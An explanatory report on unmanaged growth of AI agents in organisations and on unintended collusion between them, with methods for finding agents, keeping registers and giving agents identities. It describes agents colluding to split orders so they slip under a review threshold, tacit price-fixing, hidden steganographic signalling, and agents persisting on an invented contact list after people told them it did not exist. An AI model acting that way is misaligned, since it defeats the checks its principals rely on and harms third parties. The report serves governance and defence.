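# Unmanaged Growth of AI Agents in Organisations and the Risk of Unintended Collusion Between Them

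## What agent sprawl and unintended collusion are

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. Companies and public bodies now use agents to write code, answer customers, book travel, process claims and set prices. Agent sprawl is growth in the number of agents in an organisation beyond what anyone centrally tracks, owns or limits. Unintended collusion is coordination between agents that nobody instructed and that harms a third party, defeats a check or breaks a rule. People have mostly studied the two separately, sprawl as a matter of IT management and security, and collusion as a matter of economics and multi-agent research. The two are connected in practice because an organisation that cannot list its agents has little chance of noticing when some of them start acting together.

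### Agents and systems of agents

An agent differs from a chatbot in that it works in a repeating loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian Government, describes this loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software turns that plan into an action such as editing a file or calling a booking service, and the outcome goes back to the model as new input. Under the report's definition, a system without this loop is not an agent, however capable its model is.

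*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) offers a test that an auditor could use to identify agents. Software is an agent if it connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command line, a file system or a browser. A commercial coding assistant meets these criteria, and so does a script of a few dozen lines that an analyst wrote in an afternoon. Counting only purchased products therefore undercounts agents.

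Each agent works on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Several agents form a system when one of them can affect what another does or knows through any shared channel, such as a message, a file, a calendar, a memory store or a market price. Two running copies of the same configuration count as two agents because each has its own context.

A firm can have a multi-agent system without anyone having decided to build one. When Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026, they found that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them deliberately. The exceptions were coding agents that start their own worker agents, and assistants belonging to different employees that encounter each other in shared documents, calendars and code.

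### What agent sprawl means

Sprawl is more a problem of tracking and coordination than of permission. IBM's *AI agent sprawl* points out that even agents the IT department has approved can add to it. Forty departments might each get approval for their own invoice-reading agent while nobody keeps a combined list. Sprawl usually also includes shadow agents, which run without the organisation's approval or knowledge, and orphaned agents, which keep running after their owner, purpose or supervising agent has gone.

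Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, put the cause in a mismatch of speeds: low-code tools let companies multiply their agents without a matching growth in governance processes and expertise. The obvious response is to forbid or restrict agents. Gartner (2026), the research firm that forecasts over 150,000 agents in an average Fortune 500 company by 2028, warns that staff will then go around the controls and use unapproved tools, which would turn visible sprawl into the hidden kind. (IBM and Gartner both sell help with this problem, and Elsayed and Jones work for a governance company, so their sense of its urgency deserves some discount. The definitions hold up without it.)

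Organisations have faced a similar problem with shadow IT, the software and cloud services that employees adopt without the IT department's approval, usually to get their work done. Shadow IT grows when a person adopts something. Canale and Soulis argue that agents change the growth rate itself, because they leave behind scripts, automations and tool connections that nobody approved either, and some of those are also agents. In their model, unapproved technology grows exponentially once these leftovers produce new ones faster than the organisation retires them. For example, if a hundred leftovers produce ten more each month and the organisation retires eight, the stock grows by 2% a month even if employees adopt nothing new. Canale and Soulis state that their argument is about which quantities matter, and nobody seems to have measured the rates of production and retirement in a real firm.

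### What counts as collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures of agent groups by asking whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' goals overlap. The result is three types:

- Miscoordination: the agents have the same goal and still fail to work together.
- Conflict: the agents have different goals and fail to cooperate, so that they end up with an outcome that some of them could improve on at no cost to the others.
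- Collusion: the agents do cooperate, in a setting where people wanted them not to.

Agents in an office can come into conflict over a shared resource. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share a daily allowance of paid calls to an outside service. Each agent calls the service whenever that helps its own task. The allowance runs out well before the reset, and every task stalls, including those of the agents that used little.

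Collusion is harder to define, and Hammond and colleagues concede that it has no universal definition. The word ordinarily means secretive cooperation between parties at someone else's expense, often against a law or rule. Most parts of that meaning are hard to apply to software. It may make no sense to ascribe intent to a simple trading program. The usual distinction between explicit collusion, which involves communication, and tacit collusion, which doesn't, may blur when agents can signal in ways people would not recognise as communication. Colluding agents need not even be rivals, since two agents with compatible goals can cooperate in a way their principals would reject. This report therefore defines unintended collusion by the effect of the coordination and whether a person instructed it, without requiring secrecy or intent.

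Suppose a company has a purchasing agent and a reviewing agent that must examine every order above £10,000. Rejections slow both agents down. After some weeks, the purchasing agent starts splitting large orders into parts of £9,000, and the reviewing agent, which can see the parts arriving together, starts suggesting where to split them. Both agents now work faster, but the company has lost its check on large orders.

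The collusion would have been tacit if the reviewing agent had let the split orders through without suggesting anything, and the purchasing agent had kept splitting orders because that worked. In tacit collusion, agents coordinate only by observing and responding to one another's actions, without exchanging messages. The standard example is pricing, where each seller's agent observes that rivals match a price cut and often follow a price rise, so it stops cutting prices and customers pay more. Language-model agents have done this in simulated markets. Reid and colleagues also include steganographic collusion, in which agents hide signals inside ordinary-looking text, bids or timing.

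### Three things that look like collusion

Correlated behaviour is agents acting alike because they share a model, a prompt or a signal, without responding to one another. Suppose ten departments run purchasing agents on the same model. A news report questions a supplier's finances, and by noon all ten agents have cancelled their orders. The supplier suffers as it would from a boycott, but none of the agents responded to the others. An organisation can distinguish correlated behaviour from coordination by changing what one agent does and checking whether the others change too. In this example they wouldn't, so blocking messages between them would achieve nothing, but varying their models or prompts might help.

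The boundary between correlation and tacit collusion is less clear than that test suggests. Hammond and colleagues discuss agents that reason about copies of themselves and conclude that "my opponent will likely make the same choice as I", so cooperating is the better choice. Two pricing agents built on one model could in principle both keep prices high on this reasoning, before either has observed the other's behaviour. That is neither plain correlation nor tacit collusion as defined above. The distinction probably matters little to the person in charge, because the remedy in either case is to change the shared model.

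A spreading error occurs when one agent responds to another and takes on its mistake. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked another agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a fitting name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for four days, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list. They were cooperating as intended and did not bypass any checks or gain anything from the error, but they had no one comparing their shared belief with the facts.

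Failed coordination, which Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination, occurs when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes a plain-text request to a booking agent without specifying the departure airport or cabin class. The booking agent assumes, as it usually does, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A study by Cemri and co-authors, cited by Reid and colleagues, attributed roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems to miscoordination.

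These distinctions matter because a remedy for one problem may do nothing for another, or make it worse. A form with required fields would have fixed the flight booking. Better communication of that kind does nothing about ten agents sharing one model, and it could help the two agents split orders.

### Who governs the agents

The possible responses to a failure depend on how much authority covers the agents involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

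Under singular governance, one organisation sets all the agents' goals and permissions, controls the systems they run on, and can change or stop any of them. A typical example is an internal help desk with several specialised agents.

Under federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, as sellers do on an online marketplace. Each organisation controls its own agents and can see little of what the others' agents do, so controls such as market-wide monitoring have to be run by the marketplace or built into the agreement. In open environments, nobody governs the whole system. A purchasing agent on the public web may not be able to identify who is behind the agent it is dealing with, or whether it is dealing with an agent at all, so it is safest to assume that the other side may be hostile.

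Firms can misjudge which setting they are in. A customer-service agent built for human customers is no longer under singular governance once a customer sends their own agent. Sprawl produces a similar mistake inside the firm. Under singular governance, the organisation specifies each agent's goals and permissions, but it has not done so for a shadow agent. The firm formally has full authority over its agents, but it cannot exercise that authority over an agent it does not know exists.

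Reid and colleagues seem to define collusion too narrowly when they treat it as a failure that begins at the federated level and has no counterpart within one organisation. The order-splitting agents belong to one company, and Hammond and colleagues' point about compatible goals applies directly to them. The Gradient Institute's own earlier report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), lists agents with partly competing goals among the hazards of a system under unified control. The 2026 report also allows an "organisation" to mean a division or even a team, so much of the collusion within a single company could still count as federated.

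### Why safe agents can be unsafe together

The premise of the 2025 report is that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". Testing a single agent shows how it handles the inputs the tester chose. In a multi-agent system, many of its inputs are other agents' outputs, which change as the agents adapt to one another.

Reid and colleagues mention three agents that would naturally interact in a large firm: one in human resources that processes new hires, one in IT that grants access, and one in finance that sets up pay. The HR agent might open a provisional record for a candidate who has not yet signed. The IT agent, which treats any record as proof of employment, would then create an account. The finance agent, which treats an active account as proof that the person has started, would begin paying them. Each rule is sensible and each agent would pass its own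 test, but the company would be paying someone who doesn't work there.

Adding more agents as checkers helps less than it appears. Suppose three reviewing agents each miss one bad invoice in ten. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss the same bad invoice one time in a thousand. If they share a model and a prompt and miss the same invoices, that rises to one time in ten, and the second and third reviewers add expense without catching anything more. Real agents fall somewhere between these cases. Kim and co-authors, cited by Reid and colleagues in the 2026 report, evaluated more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agents that discuss a case before deciding may do worse still, because models trained to be agreeable tend to shift towards the apparent majority view.

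Reid and colleagues largely accept that human organisations have always had these problems and have ways of handling them, such as narrow permissions, audit trails and the rule that whoever prepares a payment may not approve it. They think many of these practices carry over to agents. However, some of the assumptions behind the practices don't hold for agents. Agents act faster than a supervisor can step in, and one flaw in a configuration repeats in every copy of it. The threat of dismissal, which keeps many human employees from going along with a colleague's scheme, does not deter an agent.

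### How sprawl and collusion connect

Sprawl makes collusion more likely and much harder to notice, but does not cause it by itself. Collusion can happen without sprawl, for example when two fully documented pricing agents settle on high prices. Even ten thousand forgotten agents cannot coordinate if they have no shared channel.

Part of the problem is that the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of agents. Twenty agents make 190 possible pairs, and two thousand make nearly two million. Most of those pairs will never affect each other, but one shared folder links all the agents that read from and write to it. Departments create such links, without thinking of them as links, whenever they give an agent access to a common calendar, code repository or customer database.

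Sprawl also hides which agents interact. Elsayed and Jones observe that tools exist for discovering agents, but few show how agents make decisions when they communicate. A firm may find both of its order-splitting agents and still not know that they interact. Delegation, where one agent passes a task and some of its authority to another, makes this worse. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing company agents, cites a maturity model that lists unmonitored delegation chains as a pattern of sprawl, alongside shadow agents and permissions that expand over time.

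Agent sprawl also leaves firms with incomplete records, which makes collusion harder to detect. According to *AGL-1* (2026), a firm whose departments deploy AI separately may not know which systems exist, who acts through them or what evidence they produce. Tacit collusion leaves no incriminating message, so the evidence lies in the pattern of several agents' actions over time, and a firm that logs only one of the agents sees only part of that pattern. Reid and colleagues note that some harms arise from many individually reasonable actions, so even a complete record would show no decisive step. Where a decisive step does exist, investigators can usually find it with good records, which firms with agent sprawl lack.

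These arguments explain how sprawl could lead to collusion, but none of these works measures whether firms with more sprawl have more collusion. The closest evidence comes from simulations that *The CASE Framework* reports second-hand, which link more mature governance to less sprawl and fewer incidents of all kinds. IBM cites a survey in which half of companies' agents worked in silos, meaning that nobody had coordinated them. Silos could reduce the risk, since agents that never interact cannot collude, but uncoordinated agents may still interact by editing the same spreadsheet.

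## Finding the agents already running and keeping a register

Finding the agents that an organisation already runs is hard because they arrive by routes that bypass the usual records of new software, and every search method misses some. Published counts of agents in large companies differ by a factor of thousands, mostly because people count different things.

### How agents multiply

Many agents arrive inside software the organisation already pays for. A supplier adds an agent to its office suite or customer database, an administrator switches the feature on, and nobody places an order that would prompt a review. Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* (2026) reports a survey of 1,050 IT leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. On average, 34% of their agents came embedded in business platforms, 36% were ready-made agents from online software suppliers, and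 their own staff had built the other 30%. The in-house share is probably too low, since IT leaders can only report the agents they know about.

Staff can now build agents with no-code tools, which let them describe a task in ordinary language or connect steps on a screen. Okta's *What is agent sprawl?* gives typical examples: marketing builds a customer chatbot, sales builds an agent to assess leads, and finance sets up a reconciliation assistant. *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, points out that these staff may not think they are deploying software. Building a workflow can feel like putting together a shortcut, but a quick script can end up with access to several systems and make decisions in them.

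Developers install coding assistants on their own computers. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 31% of respondents from companies with over $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up coding agents. Nearly a third of all respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build it in-house with these tools. Software built this way has no supplier, contract or invoice that would reveal it, and some of it will contain agents.

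Finally, agents start other agents. A coding agent may divide a job among several workers that last a few minutes, without any person deciding to create them. The scripts and automations that Canale and Soulis describe as leftovers add to the total more slowly.

### Why the counts disagree

In August 2026, an unnamed Fortune 500 customer of the security company CrowdStrike switched on agent discovery and found 18,000 agents on its devices, of which it had approved 300. The 18,000 included the coding tools Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Kiro. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike's president opened a keynote with this gap to introduce Falcon Guardian, the product that did the counting. CrowdStrike would not say how many of the other 17,700 were shadow agents.

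That omission matters because the two numbers may measure different things. A company usually approves a product once, while a sensor counts every installation. If 6,000 developers each had the same three coding tools, a sensor would report 18,000 agents, but three entries on an approval list would cover them all. Across its customers, CrowdStrike detected about 1,800 distinct AI applications but nearly 160 million installed copies, an average of roughly 89,000 per application. It is also unclear how many of the 18,000 agents were running. Columbus calls them active, but CrowdStrike's product announcement (2026) describes an inventory of both running and dormant agents.

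At the other extreme, Salesforce's respondents reported an average of 12 agents and expected 67% more within two years, which would make 20. Salesforce sells agents and the software that connects them. Its survey defined an agent as AI that can reason about goals, make decisions and carry out tasks on its own, such as an assistant that handles complex support cases from start to finish. An IT leader thinking of that example would probably count the support agent once, however many copies were running, and might not think to include a developer's coding tool. In the same survey, 83% said that most or all of their teams had adopted agents. An average of 12 seems too low for that unless each agent counted covers a lot of use.

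Gartner forecasts that an average Fortune 500 company will have over 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025, which implies more than twentyfold growth each year for three years. The 2025 figure is close to Salesforce's average, but it doesn't fit what Microsoft found. Microsoft had more than 100,000 agents on its own systems in late 2025, which alone would put the average across 500 companies at more than 200. Gartner must have used a narrower definition of an agent in 2025, or meant a typical company instead of an arithmetic average. If the 2028 forecast uses a broader definition than the 2025 figure, some of the predicted growth comes from the change in definition.

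Microsoft's later numbers have a different problem, which is that they may overstate how many agents are in use. *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*, which advertises the registry that Microsoft sells, says the company has more than 500,000 agents and that they gave employees more than 65,000 responses a day. Even if each response came from a different agent, roughly 87% of the agents would have answered nobody on an average day, though some of those may work in the background without answering anyone. Some of the half-million may also not be agents, since Powers, Jangir and Johnson (2026), who work in Microsoft's internal IT organisation, give a figure of over 500,000 for apps and agents together in *How Microsoft Does IT*.

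Vendors repeat one another's figures. Okta cites Salesforce's average of 12 as "12 or more". CrowdStrike told investors that companies have roughly 90 agents per employee, citing outside research that, according to Columbus, it did not identify. For a company of 10,000 people, that would mean about 900,000 agents, compared with Salesforce's average of 12. Before comparing two counts, it helps to know whether they cover products, configurations or running copies, whether they include dormant agents, and whether they came from a sensor or from someone's memory.

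Surveys of how well organisations know their agents are also limited because nobody can report an agent they don't know about. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports that 68% of 418 IT and security professionals had high confidence in their view of their agents, while 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, so at least half reported both. This suggests overconfidence, but an organisation that searches well will also find unknown agents, so the 82% partly measures how many organisations looked.

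In the same survey, 65% reported at least one incident involving an agent in the past year, and data exposure was the most common result. Token Security, which sells agent discovery and management, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, paid for by the security company Zenity, 47% reported an incident. The 18-point gap is a reason not to use either figure as the expected rate at any particular company.

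The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprises Are in a “Time-to-Trust” Phase* (2026) may be the most believable of these surveys because it questions its own counts. It found that 58% of organisations estimated they had between 1 and 100 agents, but noted that these estimates reflect confusion about what an autonomous agent is. Only 21% of the 285 respondents kept a real-time register. Strata, which sells identity software, paid for the survey, but respondents can more accurately report whether they have a register than how many agents are missing from it.

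### Where to look

No single record covers all the routes by which agents arrive, so a search has to combine several. Sensible places to start are those where respondents to the Token Security survey had most often found shadow agents: internal automation and scripting environments (51%), platforms for building custom assistants and plugins (47%), workflows made by developers (40%), and online business software with built-in automation (40%).

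Security software on employees' devices can detect programs that match known agents. CrowdStrike (2026) says its sensor covers supported Windows, macOS and Linux machines and shows where each agent runs and who uses it. Such software is probably the best way to find coding assistants, but its coverage depends heavily on which agents it can recognise. When Microsoft (2026) introduced similar detection in May 2026, it covered only the personal assistant OpenClaw on Windows, with plans to add Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line tool later. A scan that finds nothing could therefore mean that the organisation's agents weren't on the list yet. Device sensors also miss personal laptops and anything on a supplier's servers, and they may not distinguish an analyst's homemade agent from any other script.

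Login systems also hold evidence of running agents. When an employee connects an agent to a mailbox or a set of files, the system usually records a grant, which is permission for the application to use that data on the employee's behalf. A list of grants reveals agents on suppliers' servers that no device sensor could detect, but not agents that use a person's own login or a fixed key (a long password for software). This gap is large. In the Strata survey, 44% of organisations used or planned to use fixed keys for their agents, and 43% used or planned to use usernames and passwords. The list will also include some agents that no longer run, because grants can remain after an agent has stopped.

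Many organisations can look for agents in the bills they already receive for model use. Every agent needs a language model, and providers commonly charge by use and break the bill down by account or key. An unfamiliar key with steady traffic at three in the morning is worth investigating. Expense claims can show subscriptions that staff bought for themselves. Bills won't show agents bundled into a fixed-price licence, agents on free accounts, or agents that use an open model on the company's own hardware. They also can't distinguish an agent from a simple program that sends a model one question at a time.

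A software platform's administrator console gives the most detail about agents, but only those on that platform. Microsoft's *Discover and inventory existing agents in Agent 365 Registry* describes a registry that lists agents integrated with Microsoft 365 Copilot and automatically includes those built by Microsoft or with its Copilot Studio tool. The registry shows each agent's data sources and permissions and flags agents whose creators have left. In May 2026 Microsoft also began testing connections that import agents from Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, but many agents are still outside the registry. Respondents to Salesforce's survey had an average of 957 applications, of which only 27% were connected to one another, so a complete search by this method could mean checking hundreds of consoles.

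Network traffic can reveal unexpected connections to model providers. Microsoft's network controls cover Copilot Studio agents and agents on employees' devices, and CrowdStrike was planning to release a central gateway for AI traffic by the end of 2026. Traffic records miss agents on a supplier's servers, because those agents contact the model from the supplier's network. The records also miss employees working from home unless their traffic passes through the company's network. Encryption usually hides the content, so traffic from a person typing into a chatbot and traffic from an agent working alone may differ only in timing.

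All five methods are better at detecting an agent than at showing what it does. Elsayed and Jones found that few monitoring tools reveal much about how an agent is configured, so someone will usually have to ask the person who set it up.

### Estimating how many agents remain unseen

Ecologists estimate the fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic works for agents. Suppose a device scan finds 600 agents and a search of access grants finds 500, with 200 agents on both lists. The grants revealed 200 of the 600 agents from the device scan, or one in three. If they reveal one in three of all agents, and they revealed 500, then the total is

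600 × 500 / 200 = 1,500.

The two lists together contain 600 + 500 − 200 = 900 different agents, so about 600 agents are on neither list. (It is a coincidence that this equals the number in the device scan.)

Chance alone would usually shift the estimate by no more than about 130 in either direction, but a false assumption can shift it much further. The formula assumes that being on one list makes an agent no more likely to be on the other. This is rarely true, because agents that are easy to find one way tend to be easy to find another way. Both searches will probably find a popular coding assistant on a company laptop, connected to company files, and miss a homemade script on a rented server that uses a key a developer pasted in.

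These shared blind spots make the overlap too large and the estimate too small. Suppose the organisation really has 3,000 agents. If the searches were independent, the device scan, which finds one agent in five, would include about 100 of the 500 agents with access grants. The formula would then give the right answer, 600 × 500 / 100 = 3,000. But because both searches tend to find the same popular tools, the overlap is 200 and the formula gives 1,500. The organisation would believe that 600 agents were unseen when the true number was 2,100. Agents that neither search can detect don't affect the estimate, however many there are.

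The estimate will also be much too high if one search covers only laptops and the other only a cloud platform, because few agents can appear on both lists. The same happens if the lists use different names for the same agent and nobody matches them up. With only 20 matches in the example, the formula would give 15,000. The two searches should therefore cover the same departments and dates and count the same unit. When they do, the result is best treated as a minimum.

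An organisation can check how complete its register is by picking a few teams at random and going through everything they run, with their help. If a quarter of the agents in those teams are missing from the register, about a quarter are probably missing elsewhere. The check relies on people being willing to show what they use, which they won't be if the last person to do so got into trouble.

### What the register should hold

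Okta suggests recording at least each agent's owner, purpose, data access and creation date. Microsoft's registry automatically collects each agent's owner, the platform it was built on, where it is available, its lifecycle stage and its intended users, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026). Powers and colleagues also want a record of who made each change, when and where, because investigators and auditors will need it.

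These fields are enough for managing agents one at a time. Noticing collusion also requires knowing what agents have in common and how they can reach one another, so each entry also needs to list the agent's model and instructions, the shared channels it can read or write to, and the agents it may start or delegate to. The table shows an example entry for an agent that reads invoices.

| Field | Example entry |
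|---|---|
| Name and identifier | Invoice reader, FIN-0142 |
| Owner and deputy | Head of accounts payable; senior accounts clerk |
| Purpose | Copy amounts and dates from supplier invoices into the ledger |
| Platform and running copies | Company cloud account; 4 copies |
| Model and instructions | Model name and version; instructions last changed 3 March |
| Permissions | Read the invoice mailbox; write draft ledger entries |
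| Data | Supplier names and bank details |
| Shared channels | Invoice mailbox, ledger, finance team folder |
| Agents it may start or delegate to | None |
| Agents that depend on its output | Payment checker, FIN-0107 |
| Risk tier | Amber |
| Created, last changed, last used | 10 January, 3 March, today |
| Renewal date | 10 July |

A register with one entry per configuration, and a field for the number of running copies, avoids much of the confusion in the published counts. The four invoice readers still count as four agents, but they need only one owner and one review. The register can list short-lived workers under the agent that starts them.

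Automatic collection can fill in perhaps half of these fields. A platform's records will show who created an agent and what it can access, but a person has to supply its purpose. Even at Microsoft, staff still check the automatic inventory for accuracy and resolve discrepancies with the product teams.

### Risk tiers and the case for quick registration

A company with thousands of agents cannot review each one by hand. Powers and colleagues describe how Microsoft sorts new agents into four tiers:

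- Green: the agent gets automatic approval.
- Yellow: the maker can publish the agent at once, and a review follows.
- Amber: the maker must wait for review and approval.
- Red: the agent is too risky to run unless someone grants an exception.

An agent's tier depends on factors such as how sensitive the data is, whether the agent can change records or only read them, whether it acts outside the company, and how much it does without human involvement. An organisation might rate an agent that answers questions from the staff handbook as green, one that updates customer records as amber, and one that pays suppliers without human approval as red.

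These criteria mostly rate an agent by what it can do alone, so they can underrate an agent that checks another agent's work. In the order-splitting example, the reviewing agent only reads orders and accepts or rejects them, so it might get a low rating even though the company's whole check on large orders depends on it. It would be sensible to rate any such agent at least one tier higher.

The usual objection to approval rules, which Gartner raises, is that they drive staff to unapproved tools. Hale (2026), in *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools*, reports that two-thirds of workers use AI tools their employer has not approved. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) covers a report by the security company Reco. Both figures are about AI tools in general, many of which are not agents. It is plausible that strict approval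 rules push staff towards unapproved tools, but the figures don't establish this, since people may also use such tools where approval is easy but nobody has told them about it.

The best answer is to separate registration from approval. Registering an agent should take a minute or happen automatically, and nobody should be able to refuse it. Approval should govern what the agent can reach. Microsoft's internal practice comes fairly close to this. Employees may freely build and share simple agents that use only what they can already access, but they cannot grant an application access to company data by themselves, and reviewers check that each application asks for no more than it needs. Someone who wants a useful agent therefore has a reason to bring it forward. (How to set those limits is a matter for the agent's identity and permissions.)

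Agents can be registered automatically in at least some cases. In a CrowdStrike demonstration that Columbus describes, the sensor detected an engineer's Claude agent and enrolled it with the company's identity system without anyone filling in a form. The Cloud Security Alliance likewise recommends that creating an agent on any platform should always prompt someone to name its owner and purpose and review its permissions.

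Automatic registration has two problems. An automatic entry may make it look as if someone has reviewed the agent when nobody has, so the register should mark such entries as unreviewed. The register also becomes very long. Microsoft's administrators cannot read all of theirs, so they rely on rules and scripts that rank agents by permissions, connections and use, and flag the worst cases. I expect most large organisations to end up in the same position.

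### Renewal and retirement

Adding agents to a register is easier than removing them. Only 21% of respondents to the Token Security survey had a formal process for retiring agents. As a result, orphaned agents build up and keep their permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance calls these agents "retirement debt".

Orphaned agents can outnumber the ones doing useful work within a year. Suppose an organisation creates 40 agents a week and never retires 20% of them, or 8 a week. After a year, 416 of these have built up, all orphaned except a few recent ones that still have an owner for now. If the organisation retires the other 32 a week after an average of ten weeks, about 320 of those are running at any time, fewer than the orphaned agents. A single clean-up brings the number of orphaned agents down to zero, but it then rises again by 8 a week.

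An expiry rule can limit the number of orphaned agents. Practical 365's *Microsoft Launches Copilot Agents Without Lifecycle Support* proposes archiving and then permanently deleting any agent that no user has run for a set period, such as 90 days. If that rule caught every orphaned agent, the number would level off at about 8 × 13 = 104, because each would last 13 weeks. But it will miss some if the organisation counts any activity as use. An agent that writes a report to a shared folder every night would count as in use even if nobody had opened the folder for months. A fixed renewal date handles this better, because the agent stops unless a person confirms that it is still needed.

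Microsoft varies its rules by type of agent. Its general policy requires two owners for each agent, at least one of them a full-time employee, but it does not enforce ownership for the simplest agents, which have no files or actions. Microsoft removes an agent that belongs to one person when that person leaves. An agent that belongs to a team lasts as long as the team's site or workspace, and the team must periodically confirm that it is still responsible for the agent. In April 2026, Powers and colleagues marked some of the automation for these rules as still to be decided.

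Deleting a leaver's agents is simple but can break work that colleagues depend on. Practical 365 would prefer organisations to be able to transfer the agents to someone else, as they can with a leaver's files. But a manager who inherits thirty agents may accept them all without checking them. A reasonable compromise is to suspend the agents for a month, keep any that someone asks for and is willing to own, and delete the rest. Retiring an agent also has to include revoking its keys and access grants and retiring any agents it started, since these may otherwise remain active.

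### Putting the work in order

Gartner recommends six steps for managing sprawl:

1. Set rules for who may build and share agents, and what they may connect to.
2. Build a central inventory that includes shadow agents.
3. Define each agent's identity, permissions and life cycle, and retire redundant agents.
4. Control the information agents can use and keep it up to date.
5. Monitor what agents do and correct those that go beyond their role.
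6. Train staff and encourage responsible use.

The list is sensible, though an organisation that already has many agents should probably begin with the inventory. Andrew Obadiaru, the head of security at the testing firm Cobalt and a former auditor, told Columbus that the first step is to know what you have and then to work out what each agent can access. Unlike most people quoted on this subject, he has no agent-discovery product to sell. A company that believes it has 300 agents will write rules for 300, which may be useless if it has 18,000. The work also depends on several departments. The manager responsible for Agent 365's use inside Microsoft had expected the technology to be the hardest part, but found it harder to get IT, security and business teams to meet every week and make decisions from the same facts.

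Evidence that all this reduces harm is thin. *Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026) proposes the governance maturity model that *The CASE Framework* cites, with five levels across twelve areas. It also adds duplicate agents to the sprawl patterns already described. In 750 simulation runs, simulated organisations at the top two levels had 94.3% less sprawl and 96.4% fewer risk incidents than those at the bottom level. But whoever builds such a simulation has to decide beforehand how governance affects agents, and the size of the improvement depends on that decision. The results can show that the model is internally consistent, but not how much a real company would gain by moving up a level.

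*The CASE Framework* makes a different criticism, that maturity models measure whether governance activities exist and how widely an organisation has adopted them, but not whether those activities suit the kind of agents involved. A company with a complete register and quarterly reviews could score well and still have two agents splitting orders between them. A higher maturity level can even mean that agents are more closely connected. In *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026), a hospital at level 4 has a central system that coordinates agents across workflows. This may well be useful, but it also gives those agents more ways to affect one another.

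A manager can measure this more directly by repeating the search every few months and comparing the results with the register. Two figures would be more informative than a maturity level: the share of agents found in the new search that were already listed, and the share of listed owners who reply when asked about their agent.

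## Giving each agent an identity and limited authority

A register lists an organisation's agents, but it doesn't limit what they can access or show which of them took an action. Limiting access and tracing actions both depend on how each agent logs in. If agents use employees' passwords or share an account, the organisation cannot tell who took which action, and it cannot restrict one agent without restricting every other user of that login.

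### Why borrowed logins hide who acted

The quickest way to connect an agent to a company's systems is to give it an employee's password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards institute, describes this as already common. The systems then record the employee's name whether she acted or the agent did. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, found that many current AI systems also fail to separate an agent's actions from its user's. If a payment goes wrong, an employee cannot prove that her agent made it, and she could also blame the agent for a payment she made herself.

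Some agents cause this problem even when nobody gives them a password. For example, a coding assistant that runs under a developer's account on her laptop can do whatever she can, and its commands look like hers.

Service accounts, which belong to software instead of a person, are better only if each program has its own. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, describes a hypothetical but ordinary case in which a team short of time connects a purchasing agent to an existing service account with broad buying permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceed the company's approval limits, contract renewals at outdated prices, and changes to suppliers' bank details that the finance system approved automatically. The investigators have chat transcripts, fragments of prompts and tool logs, but no named sponsor and no single clear record.

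Fixed keys don't identify anyone either. As NIST notes, any person or program that holds the key can use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Microsoft reports that it already sees abuse of shared secrets such as these keys where agents are in use.

Shared logins also weaken the checks that might catch collusion. Suppose the purchasing agent and the reviewing agent from the order-splitting example share a service account. The order system would show a single account raising and approving orders, so an investigator might look for one faulty program instead of two agents working together. Conversely, an agent that holds two employees' passwords could prepare a payment under one name and approve it under the other, and a rule that requires two people would appear to have been followed.

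### What an agent's identity contains

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. When an agent works for a person, a service needs more than an account name, because it has to authenticate both the agent and the person and have evidence that the person meant to delegate the task.

Each running copy of an agent needs its own identifier. The register in the previous section has one entry for the invoice reader, FIN-0142, which runs as four copies. If all four shared one identifier and the third started changing bank details after reading a malicious invoice, the company would have to stop every copy and check all their work. Adding a number for each copy, such as FIN-0142-3, avoids this. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026)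 ask whether an agent's identity information should be fixed or should change with the task. A mix is probably sensible, with the configuration keeping its identifier for as long as it exists and each copy's number lasting only as long as the copy.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes tying this short-lived identity to evidence about the agent, such as a digital signature of its current code and model, and checking it at every critical operation. An agent with altered code would fail the check. However, something an agent reads can also change its behaviour, and its code and model would still match.

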